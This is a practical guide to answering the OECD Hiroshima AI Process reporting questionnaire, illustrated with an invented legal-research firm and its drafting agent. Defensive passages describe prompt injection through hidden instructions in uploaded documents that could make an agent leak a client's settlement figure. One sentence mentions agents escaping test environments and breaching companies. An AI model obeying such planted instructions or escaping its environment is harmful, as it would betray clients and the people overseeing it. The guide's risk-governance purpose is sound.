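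The statements about checks may also be compatible. Staff could confirm that a company is in an eligible country and has filled in every field, but not review its answers. However, the current terms include no promise of even these checks, and an organisation gains nothing by relying on such checks.

### How long a report takes

In its instructions for the pilot, the OECD estimated that the form takes about three to four hours, "depending on the availability of information and internal coordination". An application developer has up to 72 questions and sub-questions to answer, so the estimate allows roughly two and a half to three and a half minutes for each. That is enough time to tick boxes and paste in existing text, but not to find out who in the company has the authority to stop a release or to agree on how to describe the process.

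The estimate may not fit the final form either. In the same instructions, the OECD described open-ended questions and yes-or-no questions with optional text fields, but did not mention the long lists of boxes that now take up much of the form.

Companies that have reported talk mostly about the internal coordination it required. Many of the companies interviewed by University of Tokyo researchers valued the preparation as much as the published report. They had to coordinate across departments, agree on terms and clarify who was responsible for what. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also lists capacity-building and coordination as the internal benefits that participants reported. The ministry promotes the framework, and its summary is based on feedback from organisations that chose to take part.

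So the estimate doesn't include most of the work that companies praise. Whether that counts as extra work depends on the company's plans. A firm that already meant to organize its AI governance can use the form as an agenda, and the report then adds perhaps a day. For a firm with no such plans, the three or four hours of typing will be the smallest part of the work. Firms that already prepare documents for the EU AI Act can reuse some of them.

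The effort and benefit of reporting also depend on a company's size. A large company may need answers from its legal, security, product and personnel departments, and can expect several rounds of approval. In a ten-person firm, the same three people may know all the answers, so the firm needs fewer meetings but also gains less from them. Its difficulty is more likely to be getting suppliers to tell it how they trained or tested their models.

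The OECD lets respondents save a draft online and return to it. It also supplies the questions as a Word file, which organisations can circulate internally but cannot submit. Circulating the file before starting the online form is an easy way to find out how long the report will take.

### What companies hope to gain

The Tokyo researchers grouped the motives they heard by the audience a company was writing for. Companies writing for the OECD and the G7 wanted to be visible in AI governance and to show that they followed international norms. Those writing for governments hoped to win trust and influence future rules. Those writing for business customers and technical partners wanted to make contracts clearer and settle who is responsible for which risk. Those writing for the general public wanted to present the company as ethical. Managers also wanted to inform their own staff about AI governance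 and align them internally.

These findings come from a narrow group. Bogen and colleagues note that the 11 organisations were mainly Japanese companies, along with four American firms. All had reported early, so they were likely to include the framework's keenest supporters. A Japanese telecoms group can also more realistically aim to influence regulation than the ten-person company with the contract tool can.

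For that company, business customers are the most important audience. If its clients already send it questionnaires about AI risk, it can answer some of the questions by linking to its public report. Bogen and colleagues found that some small developers had used their reports for a similar purpose, citing many standards in detail to signal that they were more mature than their size would suggest. Others mixed substance with promotion and treated the report as a way to gain visibility.

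It is less certain that buyers read these reports. Bogen and colleagues recommended that governments and large deployers consider counting a good report in a supplier's favour when they award contracts, form partnerships or grant funding, which suggests that this is not yet common practice. Many of the companies in the Tokyo interviews also said that the framework was poorly understood by the public and inside their own organisations. Before a small firm spends a week on a report for its customers, it should ask two or three of them whether they would read it.

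Salesforce, a business software company, makes the most ambitious case for taking part. It is an interested party, since it has reported under both versions, contributed to the second, and sells AI agents to companies in many countries. It argues that its customers must now prepare separate compliance documents for each jurisdiction even when the AI agent and its safeguards are identical. One of its examples is a medium-sized logistics company that uses agents for cross-border freight and has no AI governance team. Salesforce believes a common reporting framework would make safety commitments made in San Francisco count in Tokyo and Brussels, and would let smaller companies afford to demonstrate responsible practice.

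The problem that Salesforce describes is real, but a report does not yet solve it. Under the OECD's terms, participation is not equivalent to compliance with another framework, and no regulator has to accept a report in place of its own paperwork. The logistics company would still need the separate documents and would also have to write the report. Salesforce makes a more modest and stronger argument that a single public platform moves companies from "trust me" to "show me". A customer can now find Salesforce's answers next to those of Microsoft and OpenAI, although publication doesn't establish how far to believe them.

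### Reasons to stay out

Some organisations have good reasons not to report. A report takes staff time every year, and a small firm may have nobody to spare. An adviser or niche supplier may need facts that it cannot get from its clients or from model developers. Bogen and colleagues also heard concerns about duplication, and a company that already publishes detailed documents on its models may mostly be copying them into a new form.

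The gain in reputation is also uncertain. Bogen and colleagues argued that companies with strong practices had less reason to report under version 1, because outsiders could hardly tell them apart from weaker ones. The boxes in version 2.0 make gaps easier to see, which should attract companies with good practices and put off those with poor ones. That is useful for readers, but a firm with little in place that reports will publish its shortcomings. Such a firm might do better to use the Word file as a private checklist for a year, since it would get most of the internal benefit without attesting to anything in public.

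Specialised firms that thought version 1 was meant for foundation model developers now have less reason not to report. They can find their own role in the version 2 form, and both application developers and deployers have filed reports.

On balance, a small application developer has the strongest case for reporting if it sells to large or public customers, already has written policies, and keeps having to explain them. A deployer whose customers have never asked how it uses AI has the weakest case. For firms in between, much depends on whether they can keep the report accurate for a full year.

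### When to submit

The OECD accepts reports at any time, so the deadlines affect only which reports it includes in its analysis. In their November article, OECD staff analysed 31 reports submitted between June and September. From early December 2026, a company has about six weeks until the January cut-off for the forthcoming analytical report. A company that needs longer to get its facts right loses little by submitting in February, because the OECD will still publish its report.

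An organisation that needs its report online by a certain date, for instance for a tender, should allow for a delay. The OECD lists all 31 of the summer's reports with the same publication date, 2 October 2026, so the earliest had waited at least three months. The OECD has since published reports on several dates in November, which suggests that newer ones no longer have to wait for a batch.

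## Answering the questions, theme by theme

Most of the form's 31 questions are quick to answer once the right person has the facts. A few require the respondent to judge which risks it would refuse to take, who really controls a release, and how much of the work it can fairly leave to a supplier.

Halden is an invented company with 30 employees. It sells law firms a research assistant built on another company's language model. When a lawyer types a question, the assistant searches a database of judgments that Halden licenses, and the model writes an answer with citations. Halden has never trained or fine-tuned a model, so it reports as an application developer. It also reports as a small enterprise (10 to 49 employees). At least one real legal-research company, Jus Mundi in France, appears on the OECD's list of 2026 reports.

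Halden first has to collect facts from its own staff. The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) includes a worksheet that departments can fill in and pass on. The handbook advises being honest about the current situation and continuing to improve, rather than aiming for perfect compliance. It predates version 2.0, where answering honestly takes more care because many answers are now tick boxes, and a tick cannot show "partly" or "for one product only". A sensible rule is to tick a box only if someone could produce a document, log or system setting to back it up, and to explain partial practices in the nearest text field.

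### Classifying risks (question 1)

Question 1 is about how an organisation defines and sorts AI risks. The OECD's options include an internal list of risk types, extra safeguards for dangerous capabilities, alignment with outside frameworks, and consultation with outsiders.

A one-page list of risks is enough for Halden. Its assistant might cite a judgment that does not exist or that a higher court has overturned. It might reveal one client's confidential facts to another customer. An uploaded document might contain hidden instructions that change how the assistant behaves (prompt injection). These entries are more useful than headings such as "ethical risk" because an engineer can test for each one.

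Two of the outside frameworks named in the question come up again later in the form. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, built around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. Independent bodies can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, but NIST offers no certificate for its framework. If Halden has only borrowed some headings from NIST, it should say so in the space provided so that readers don't assume it has a full programme.

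### When a severe risk becomes "unreasonable" (question 1A)

Question 1A, on thresholds for severe risks, is the hardest on the form. Its wording closely follows the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, in which 16 AI companies promised to define when such risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards.

A developer might set a capability threshold at the point where a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed under version 1, describes two such thresholds. A model that scores "High" needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI can deploy it, and one that scores "Critical" needs them before OpenAI can develop it further. The answer doesn't specify how small the remaining risk must be before the safeguards count as sufficient.

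A harm-severity threshold is based on the damage a system could cause, which the OECD suggests judging by impact, reversibility and scale. It refers respondents to the NIST framework and to ISO 31000, a general risk management standard. This approach suits companies that know who uses their product and for what. The same language model can do little damage in a recipe app and a great deal in a hospital, and the recipe company and the hospital can judge this better than the model's developer. A developer that sells to many kinds of customers cannot foresee every use, so it has more reason to base its thresholds on capabilities.

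Severity doesn't account for likelihood. A leak of client documents is equally severe whether it happens once a decade or once a week. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, discusses thresholds that combine the two. For instance, a company might decide that its system must not raise the probability of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. Such risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably.

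Even the largest developers have not settled on numerical thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists in a table the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called Anthropic's safety framework comparatively detailed but urged the company to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

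Large developers may also use more than one definition of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU AI Act, overlaps with the company's older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI notes that the older document may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on specific legal thresholds for computing power. A company with more than one definition should state in its answer to question 1A which one governs its decisions.

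Halden has no means of measuring whether its supplier's model could help to build a weapon, so it should use harm severity. A weak answer might read:

> We take severe risks seriously. We follow industry best practice and assess every risk case by case to keep it at an acceptable level.

A strong one would commit Halden to something:

> We treat a risk as severe if it could damage a client's legal position or reveal confidential information. Two failures are unreasonable however rarely they occur: showing one customer's documents to another, and showing a user a citation to a judgment that does not exist. We do not release a version that produces either in testing, and we switch off the affected function if either happens in use. We accept that some answers will be incomplete, because users can open and check the sources. We leave thresholds for weapons and cyber capabilities to our model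 supplier, and we review its published policy every year.

The weak answer is so general that a bank or a toy manufacturer could file it unchanged. A customer who reads the strong answer knows what would make Halden stop, and could later point to an incident and ask whether Halden did. Halden also names a risk that it accepts, which makes its two refusals easier to believe.

The strong answer still depends on what testing can detect. Suppose Halden runs 600 test questions and finds no invented judgments. A common statistical rule of thumb divides three by the number of trials, so Halden can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%, if the test questions resemble its customers' questions. If customers ask 2,000 questions a day, a rate just under 0.5% would still produce almost ten invented judgments daily. To support its promise, Halden therefore needs both a clean test and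 a safeguard in the live product, such as software that looks up every citation in the database before the user sees it.

### Testing and the decision to release (question 2)

Question 2 begins with a long list of ways to find risks before and after release. The main difficulty for a small firm is deciding which of them it can claim. If two Halden engineers spend a day trying to extract other customers' files, that is internal red teaming. Testing accuracy on 600 legal questions belongs under internal benchmarks instead.

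Halden's supplier hired outside testers, who examined the model, but no independent tester has attacked Halden's database, its document upload or the instructions it gives the model. Halden should therefore not tick "independent third-party red teaming". It can mention the supplier's tests under "other" and cite the supplier's published results.

OpenAI reported that more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o before launch. It also named the US and UK government AI safety institutes and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo, as outside assessors. Readers can check these details against the published system card.

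Small firms can be just as specific without a testing department, as long as they know what they are looking for. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) quotes a version 2.0 report from a company with fewer than ten employees. The company assesses each AI tool for "which connectors and tools it can reach" and for what the tool could do without a human.

The box on multilingual testing, which comes from the New Delhi commitments, also covers work with local partners on under-represented languages. If Halden tests its assistant in English and French because its customers use both, it has done multilingual testing but nothing for under-represented languages. Halden can tick the box only if it names the two languages in the space beside it.

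Question 2A is about the decision to release a system. Besides naming the decision-makers and their evidence, respondents have to explain how far they can trust the test results. Halden's managing director might be tempted to write:

> Our leadership team approves all releases after thorough testing. We only deploy systems that meet our high standards of safety, security and fairness.

Nobody could tell from this who would stop a bad release, or on what grounds. A better answer describes an ordinary release at Halden:

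> The head of product proposes a release. The head of legal content, a qualified lawyer, can block it. Only the managing director can overrule her, and must give reasons in writing. All three see the results of a 600-question test and a security check, along with the list of open incidents. The test contains few questions on employment law, so we treat a pass in that field with caution. Three customers try each new version for two weeks before general release, and we can restore the old version within an hour. We repeat the whole test when our supplier changes its model.

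The power to overrule may be the detail companies least want to publish. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. In a 30-person firm, the managing director may own the business, so a promise never to overrule anyone would be hard to believe, but written reasons for overruling would at least leave a record.

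The last sentence of the answer covers a risk specific to firms that build on other companies' models. A supplier can change a model without Halden releasing anything, and the assistant may then behave differently. A release process that covers only Halden's own code would miss the change.

### From incident reports to repairs (questions 2B to 6)

For question 2B, Halden should describe what happens after a complaint. A lawyer reports that the assistant relied on an overturned judgment. Halden logs the report, searches its records for other users who received the same citation, and warns them. An engineer finds that the weekly database update had skipped one appeal court. Halden repairs the update, adds the case to its test questions, and moves "overturned judgments" higher on its risk list. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered "yes" to version 1's yes-or-no question on the subject.

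The question also covers incidents that other organisations share. Halden could follow its supplier's notices and the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents. If nobody at Halden reads either, it should leave them out of its answer.

Question 3 covers channels for sending and receiving such reports. In 3A, respondents mark which of 12 groups can use the channels, and whether access is permanent or depends on the case. Halden's support address is always open to business customers, while Halden contacts its supplier or a data protection authority only when an incident concerns them. Halden should tick the general public only if outsiders can find out how to write in, because 3B calls for public web addresses or details on how to submit a report.

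Question 4 covers incentives for people who disclose flaws. OpenAI described a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding vulnerabilities, and a grant programme for cybersecurity research. Halden cannot afford either, but it could publish a disclosure policy with a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue researchers who report flaws in good faith. If it has no such policy, it should tick "not applicable". There is also a box for "internal incentives and culture", which almost any employer could tick.

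Question 5 is about standards for assessing risk, and the list in 5A includes different kinds of document. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty, which companies cannot join. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is for model providers, so Halden does not "use" it just because its supplier has signed. The OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI is more relevant. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* explains that the OECD published it on 19 February 2026 to help enterprises apply the OECD's AI Principles and its guidelines for multinational companies.

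Question 6 covers cooperation on risks that could spread widely through society or the economy. Halden has one such risk, since a single error in its database could reach court filings by dozens of law firms. The OECD offers "not applicable" as an answer but not "no". It also counts a company's own employees as stakeholders, so a firm that has only discussed such a risk internally can tick a box for standing collaboration. If Halden has not discussed the risk with a bar association or anyone else outside the company, it would do better to choose "not applicable" and explain why in the comments.

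### Managing risk from design to daily use (questions 7 and 8)

Question 7 consists of a table with six stages in the life of an AI system. Short, concrete entries work best:

| Stage | Halden's entry |
|---|---|
| Plan and design | A lawyer reviews each new feature against the risk list before work starts |
| Collect and process data | Weekly import of judgments, with automatic checks for missing courts and overturned cases |
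| Build, integrate and interpret model | A fixed version of the supplier's model, with instructions to rely only on retrieved judgments |
| Verify and validate | 600 test questions and one day of internal red teaming |
| Deploy | Two-week trial with three customers, with the old version ready to restore |
| Operate and monitor | Automatic look-up of every citation, an incident log and a monthly review |

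In 7A, respondents explain how these practices fit together, how often they review them, and which events trigger a review. Halden could explain that the monthly review adds new incidents to the test questions, and that a change of supplier, a serious incident or a move into another country's jurisdiction triggers an extra review. It should not repeat the table in sentences.

Question 7B is about data quality and fairness. Halden trains no models, but it still has something to report because its database shapes every answer. If the database covered the higher courts well and housing tribunals badly, large commercial landlords, whose disputes more often reach the higher courts, would get better research than tenants. Halden should state which courts the database covers and where the gaps are.

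By contrast, OpenAI, a model developer, reported that most of its effective testing and safeguards come after the first stage of training, because filtering the data cannot deal with harms that depend on context. It still filters out some material, including child sexual abuse images and some personal information.

Question 8 lists security measures for testing. Halden can tick separate test environments, access controls, and dummy data in place of real client documents. It cannot tick "locally hosted testing environments", because the model runs on its supplier's servers. The list is meant to describe how an organisation tests, and few products need every measure, so an unticked box is not a failing in itself. OpenAI reported that it uses secured environments mainly for unreleased models, sensitive data and red-team exercises.

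### Copyright and privacy (questions 9 and 10)

Halden trains no models, so it should tick "not applicable" for the training safeguards in 9A. That answer leaves out its most important copyright practice, the licence for its database, which includes summaries written by a publisher's editors. Halden can describe the licence in the comments at the end of the theme. In 9B, which covers outputs, it can tick the box for a contact point if rights holders have somewhere to complain. It should also explain under "other" whether the assistant can reproduce whole summaries.

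In its 2025 answer on copyright, OpenAI said it removes duplicate texts from its training data so that a model is less likely to memorise them. Version 2.0 has no separate box for this measure. A developer that uses it should add it under "other", because readers will learn more from it than from a tick for a "transformative" process.

The main privacy concern for Halden's customers is that the confidential facts lawyers type into the assistant go to the model supplier. For 10A, Halden should write down what it sends, how long the supplier keeps it, whether the supplier may train on it, and whether customers can change any of these settings. Encryption, which has its own box in question 10, protects the data in transit but does not stop the supplier from keeping it.

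The question also has a box for privacy-enhancing technologies, such as adding statistical noise to data or computing on data while it stays encrypted. Halden uses none of them, and deleting names from a few test files would not count as one, so it should leave the box empty.

### When the supplier is responsible for security (question 11)

Question 11, on cybersecurity, has a box in each of its four parts for duties delegated to a supplier. Ticking it is often accurate for a small firm such as Halden, which has no model weights or servers to protect.

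Halden can honestly choose this option if the risk lies in the supplier's systems and the contract obliges the supplier to deal with it. Halden should find the clause before it ticks the box, because small firms often buy access to a model on standard terms, which may promise little about security. If it can't find one, it hasn't delegated the work and is only hoping that the supplier does it. Halden should also have some way of checking that the supplier does the work, such as an annual audit report.

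The box hides a gap when a firm uses it to cover duties that no supplier could perform. Each part of the question contains some of these:

| Part of question 11 | What the supplier can take on | What stays with Halden |
|---|---|---|
| A. Governance and assessments | Assessing and repairing the model and its servers | Planning for attacks through uploaded documents, and training its own staff |
| B. Technical controls | Physical security and monitoring of the servers | Secure logins and access records for its own product |
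| C. Sensitive assets | Model weights | Customers' documents and the licensed database |
| D. Insider risk | Vetting the supplier's employees | Vetting Halden's employees who can open customer files |

Halden should therefore tick the delegation box alongside its own controls. However, the instructions in the OECD's Word version of the form allow several answers only where a question is marked "Please select all that apply". Parts A and B have this mark, but parts C and D do not. This is probably an oversight, since organisations usually protect sensitive assets with more than one measure. If the online form does allow only one choice, Halden should tick one of its own controls and explain the division of work in 11E, the written answer on security.

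A poor answer to 11E would be:

> Our model and cloud providers are global leaders in security. We delegate cybersecurity to them by contract, so our customers benefit from world-class protection.

Halden could write this instead:

> Our supplier holds the model weights and secures the servers that run the model. Under our contract, it must tell us about a breach within 72 hours and send us its annual audit report, which our lead engineer reads. We are responsible for everything else. We encrypt stored customer documents. Only staff who need them for support can open them, and we log each access and review permissions every quarter. Before each release, we test whether hidden instructions in an uploaded document can make the assistant reveal other files.

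The poor answer might be accurate about the supplier, but the most likely cause of a leak at Halden is an employee opening the wrong file or a flaw in Halden's own upload function. A customer reading the better answer can see who is responsible for each part and ask for the audit report. Because attackers can read the report too, Halden describes its controls without naming the software it runs or explaining how to get past the controls. A company can leave out an unrepaired weakness and still be honest, as long as it doesn't claim a control it lacks.

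### Repairing flaws and watching the live product (questions 12 and 13)

Question 12 covers what an organisation does once it knows about a vulnerability. Halden can tick the boxes for tracking reports, investigating them, and developing and testing fixes. Another box is for disclosure programmes that follow ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111, two standards on receiving and handling vulnerability reports, so a firm that only replies to emailed reports should leave it blank.

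Question 13, on monitoring after release, has only three specific boxes, one of them for emergency controls on AI agents. The label "Conduct post-deployment monitoring" could describe a full-time team or one engineer who checks a chart once a week. So Halden should use "other" to write that it tracks how often the automatic look-up rejects a citation, and that it investigates if the rate doubles within a week. Question 14, the last in this theme, covers agents.

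### What the organisation publishes (questions 15 to 19)

Halden has a public help page that lists the courts in its database, the date of the last update, and the tasks lawyers should not use the assistant for. This is enough for a "yes" to question 15, on public documentation. In 15A, the OECD asks what an organisation publishes "for any of your AI products", so a company with one well-documented product and nine undocumented ones could tick every box. Companies with several products should state which ones their answers cover.

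In its 2025 report, Anthropic answered a question about risk metrics by referring readers to sections of its own website. This saves work and avoids having two versions of the same text, but a company can change a web page after the OECD has published the report. If Halden uses links in this section, it should summarise the content in a sentence, then give the link and the date of the version it is citing.

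Question 16 is about sharing the results of risk evaluations. Halden gives customers a summary of its test results under a confidentiality agreement, which counts as "protected information sharing". It should tick "public documentation" only if it also publishes the results. The help page describes the assistant's limits but contains no test scores.

Question 17 concerns privacy policies, which can cover personal data, users' prompts "and/or" the system's outputs. An ordinary website privacy notice might qualify on a generous reading. Halden should check whether its notice covers the questions lawyers type in, and answer "no" if it covers only cookies and newsletter subscriptions.

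Halden can tick "not applicable" for question 18, on sources of training data. Model developers have to indicate how they provide information about their sources, including the work of people who label or enrich data, but they do not have to name the sources. In 18A, the OECD asks for links only to information that is already public, so a developer could tick "protected information sharing" and reveal nothing to ordinary readers. A developer that wants credit for openness should at least describe the main categories of data and the period they cover.

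Question 19 is for any other transparency measures. Halden has none and answers "no".

### Usage statistics and compliance costs (question 20)

Question 20, on usage statistics, also comes from the New Delhi commitments, whose signatories can publish the statistics themselves or contribute them to international efforts. A company with hundreds of millions of users can show how use differs between occupations or countries without exposing any individual user.

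Halden could not do this as safely. If only two of its customers practise maritime law, a chart of questions by legal field might reveal that one of them has a large new case. A firm with few customers and confidential data can reasonably answer "No", and Halden can give the reason in the comments.

The optional field after question 20 is for staff time and annual spending on "compliance activities". The OECD does not specify whether that term covers only the report or all of a company's work on AI rules. Halden should separate the two, for example by writing "25 staff hours for this report, and about 15 working days a year for security audits, customer questionnaires and legal advice on AI." A single unexplained total could mislead anyone who compares it with another firm's.

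### Who is accountable (questions 21 to 25)

Question 21 has boxes for the bodies involved in AI risk, from the board of directors to an independent advisory group. Halden's board consists of its two founders and an investor. Halden can tick "Board of Directors oversight" if the board regularly discusses AI risk and the minutes show it. In 21A, it should explain that one founder is also the managing director, because readers would otherwise assume that the board and management are separate groups that check each other.

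The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a useful structure for 21A. The code it covers is for providers of general-purpose AI models and does not apply to Halden, but the paper distinguishes four responsibilities that Halden could use: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The head of product could own the assistant's risks and manage them day to day. An engineer could support that work and monitor the results, and the board would oversee the work. The head of product should not be the only person responsible for assurance, which means checking that the arrangements work.

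A small firm will have to give some people two roles, and it should say which roles it has combined. Halden might write that its lead engineer runs the security controls and reviews them, and that an outside consultant repeats the review once a year. The OECD also wants respondents to distinguish bodies that advise from those that decide. The answer must match 2A, where Halden said that its head of legal content can block a release.

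Question 22 covers staff training. "Every new employee has a two-hour session, and the support team practises handling an incident twice a year" is easier to assess than "All staff receive regular training". Respondents can also mention confidential channels for raising concerns. In a firm of 30, a mailbox that the managing director reads offers little confidentiality, so Halden might pay an outside lawyer to receive complaints.

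For question 23, on incident records, Halden can describe the log it mentioned in 2B. It should add who opens an entry, who closes it, and when an incident must go to the managing director or an outside party. Its two unreasonable failures from question 1A are obvious candidates for immediate escalation. Five answers (2B, 3, 12, 13 and 23) draw on the same process, and in a larger company a different person may write each one. One person should compare all five before submission, because readers of a public report can easily spot contradictions.

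Question 24 is about sharing research and good practice on managing risk. A talk at a legal technology conference about preventing false citations would count, but a product demonstration would not.

Question 25 is also about standards, this time for governance policies, and again lists the NIST framework and the ISO/IEC standards. Halden can reuse its answer to question 5 if that answer is also true of its governance policies. The OECD puts ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 in the same box, but a company can follow 27001, which covers information security, without following 42001. Halden should therefore use 25A to name the one it follows and state whether it holds a certificate.

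### Labelling, research and public benefit (questions 26 to 31)

Question 26 is about telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Halden's users know this because they bought the system, but their clients may not, since a lawyer can paste an answer straight into a letter. Halden puts a notice above each answer and keeps it in exported documents, so it can tick the boxes for user disclosure and labelling. In 26A, it can explain that users can delete the notice.

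Question 27 covers the marking of AI-generated content. A visible label is called "manifest disclosure", and hidden information in the file is called "latent disclosure". The OECD also mentions C2PA, an industry standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a file. Halden can answer "yes" because it has a visible notice, and it can tick only the box for manifest disclosure. Hidden marks would be of little use in text that lawyers copy and rewrite.

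A company answering questions 28 to 31 can easily describe ordinary business as research or charity. One option in question 28 is research and investment in "system performance and outcomes", which could describe nearly all software development. Halden should claim it only for work beyond routine product testing, such as paying a university to study false citations. Similarly, in question 29, on socio-economic and environmental research, Halden should not count choosing a cheaper model that happens to use less electricity as a research initiative.

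Question 30 is about helping people understand AI. A free course for law students on checking AI-generated citations would qualify, and customer training might qualify if it covers the assistant's limits as well as its features. For question 31, on projects with public benefits, Halden could describe the free access it gives to two legal-aid clinics. It should state how many people use that access, since the benefit depends on use.

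The form marks required questions with an asterisk, but not the written follow-ups to questions 28 to 31, so a company may be able to tick "yes" to supporting digital literacy and public-benefit projects without giving an example. Halden should give an example for each "yes" and otherwise answer "no" or "not applicable", since a 30-person firm loses little by admitting that it runs no research programme.

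## Answering the questions about AI agents

Until now, Halden's research assistant has followed a fixed sequence of searching the database, writing an answer and showing it to the lawyer. Suppose the company releases a version that can also draft court filings. A lawyer opens a case and asks for a defence to a claim for unpaid rent. The model splits the task into steps, chooses what to look up in the judgments database and the client's case file, writes the document and saves it in the case folder. The product is now an AI agent, so Halden has to revisit answers throughout the form.

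### Why the model is only part of the risk

In this release, Halden changed what its supplier's model can access but not the model itself. Suppose the landlord's lawyers send a document with a hidden instruction to state the tenant's highest settlement offer in the next draft. The old assistant could not reveal the figure because it could not open the case file, but the new one can find it and put it into a filing that the landlord will read. If the new assistant could also send email, the figure might leave the law firm before anyone had seen the draft. The supplier tested only the model, but the danger comes as much from the agent's tools, data and permissions.

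A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, memory and permissions. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD, has published guidance on how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk.

Errors also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time (0.99 to the power of 20). Halden therefore can't tell from its test of 600 single questions how often the agent produces a sound filing, and has to test whole tasks to find out.

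*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes recent cases in which agents escaped test environments and breached outside companies, including a breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### What counts as an agent

In a note to question 14, the OECD defines AI agents as systems that sense their surroundings and act on them "with a degree of autonomy". Agents work towards particular goals, call on tools when they need them, and adjust when their inputs or circumstances change. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that break down tasks, collaborate and pursue complex objectives over long periods. Developers design these systems to work in less predictable settings with minimal human supervision. Both definitions come from the OECD's February 2026 paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, which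 compared existing definitions.

Question 14 is about whether an organisation develops or deploys "agentic AI systems", which the OECD defines more loosely there as systems that can autonomously plan, act or use tools. Halden has a single agent, so its product counts as agentic AI under this definition but not under the one in the note. Halden should answer "yes", because a customer looking for agent controls would take a "no" to mean that there is no agent. The definition is broad, since even a chatbot that looks up train times uses a tool. A company with a borderline product can also answer "yes" and describe in 7A, the written answer on risk management, how little the product can do.

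The word "deploy" also covers tools for the company's own staff. If Halden's engineers write software with a coding agent, Halden would have to answer "yes" even without the drafting feature. With both, it has one set of boxes for a coding agent that can change its own code and a drafting agent that can change its customers' files, so it needs to explain any control that covers only one of them.

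### The four kinds of control in question 14

In 14A, organisations that answered "yes" tick the categories of control they apply. There is no box for delegating the work to a supplier, though there is one for cybersecurity. This suits Halden because it decides what its agent can open and change. Each category covers several measures, so one tick may mean a single modest control or a whole programme.

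| Category in 14A | Halden's control | Evidence Halden should have |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent may do | It can read the judgments database and the open case file, and can save drafts only in that case's folder. It has no email and no link to any court. Each task stops after 40 actions. | The current permission settings, and a test in which the agent requests another client's file and the system refuses |
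| Human approval and interruption | The agent needs the lawyer's permission to replace an existing draft. A button stops the task at any point. | Records of approvals and refusals, and a test of the button halfway through a task |
| Monitoring | An alert reaches an engineer when the agent requests a forbidden file or hits the limit of 40 actions. | Last quarter's alerts, with a note of what the engineer did about each |
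| Logging | The system records every search, every file opened and every draft saved. | One complete log from which a colleague can reconstruct the task |

Halden can tick all four boxes, but only because its controls go beyond instructions to the model. An instruction never to open other clients' files is a weak limit, since hidden text in a document may override it. Software that blocks such requests works whatever the model produces. This matters particularly in law firms, where lawyers on one case may be forbidden to see another client's files, and an agent with access to the whole document store could break that rule in seconds.

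Halden's human approval step is the pause before the agent overwrites a draft. A lawyer files the finished document because the agent has no connection to the court, which is a limit on the agent's actions rather than an approval step. Approval can also become automatic. If lawyers approved 2,000 replacements last month and refused none, either the agent is excellent or the lawyers aren't reading the changes. Halden should check how often lawyers refuse, and how quickly they click, before it presents the step as a safeguard.

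Logging records what an agent did so that an engineer can check it afterwards, while monitoring alerts someone to a problem in time to act. A company that stores every action but has nobody reading the records should tick only the logging box. Agent logs also create a second copy of confidential material, so Halden has to include them in its privacy answer (10A) and state how long it keeps them.

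The last box, "Not currently implemented", could mean that the company plans controls or that it has none. Because respondents may tick several boxes, it can also appear next to a control that exists. A company that ticks it should explain under "other" what is missing and when it expects to have it.

14A has no written answer beyond "other" and the field for tools and metrics, and the comments box for this theme comes just before question 14. The best place for a fuller account is 7A, where the OECD invites organisations to distinguish agents from other AI systems. Halden could write:

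> Our drafting agent works on one case at a time. It can read that case's file and our judgments database, and it can save drafts, but it cannot send or file anything. Before each release we run 60 complete drafting tasks, 15 of them with hidden instructions in the documents. We review the agent's permissions every quarter and whenever we add a tool. Our engineers also use a coding agent. It can propose changes to our software, but an engineer must approve each one. We do not yet have automatic alerts for it.

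The final sentence keeps Halden's tick for monitoring honest. Without it, readers would assume that the alerts cover both agents.

### Identifying risks from agents

Question 2, on finding risks, has a box for practices specific to agents, with space for details. Halden can describe the 60 drafting tasks and a list of everything the agent can read or change. It should not overstate a clean result. By the rule of thumb from question 1A, the true failure rate could still be almost 5% after 60 tasks without a failure, and almost 20% after 15 tasks with hidden instructions and no failures. This is a good reason to rely more on the permission limits than on the tests.

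Agents also appear in 1A itself, where organisations may explain how their risk thresholds take account of them. Halden had already said it would not accept the failure of showing one customer's documents to another. It can now add a second unacceptable failure, in which the agent uses one client's file in another client's filing, even if both are clients of the same law firm. Question 11A, on cybersecurity, has a box for threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack a system and how. The box gives "agentic security" as an example. Halden can tick it if it has written down each step by which a hostile document could lead to a leaked settlement figure, along with the control that blocks that step.

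### Several agents at once

Another box in question 2 covers risks from interactions among agents. Organisations that tick it must explain how they monitor their own agents' interactions with other agents, or how they assess the risk. One agent's mistake can become another agent's input. For example, if a firm's intake agent enters the wrong date for a tenant's last payment, a drafting agent may base a whole defence on that date, even if the drafting agent itself works correctly.

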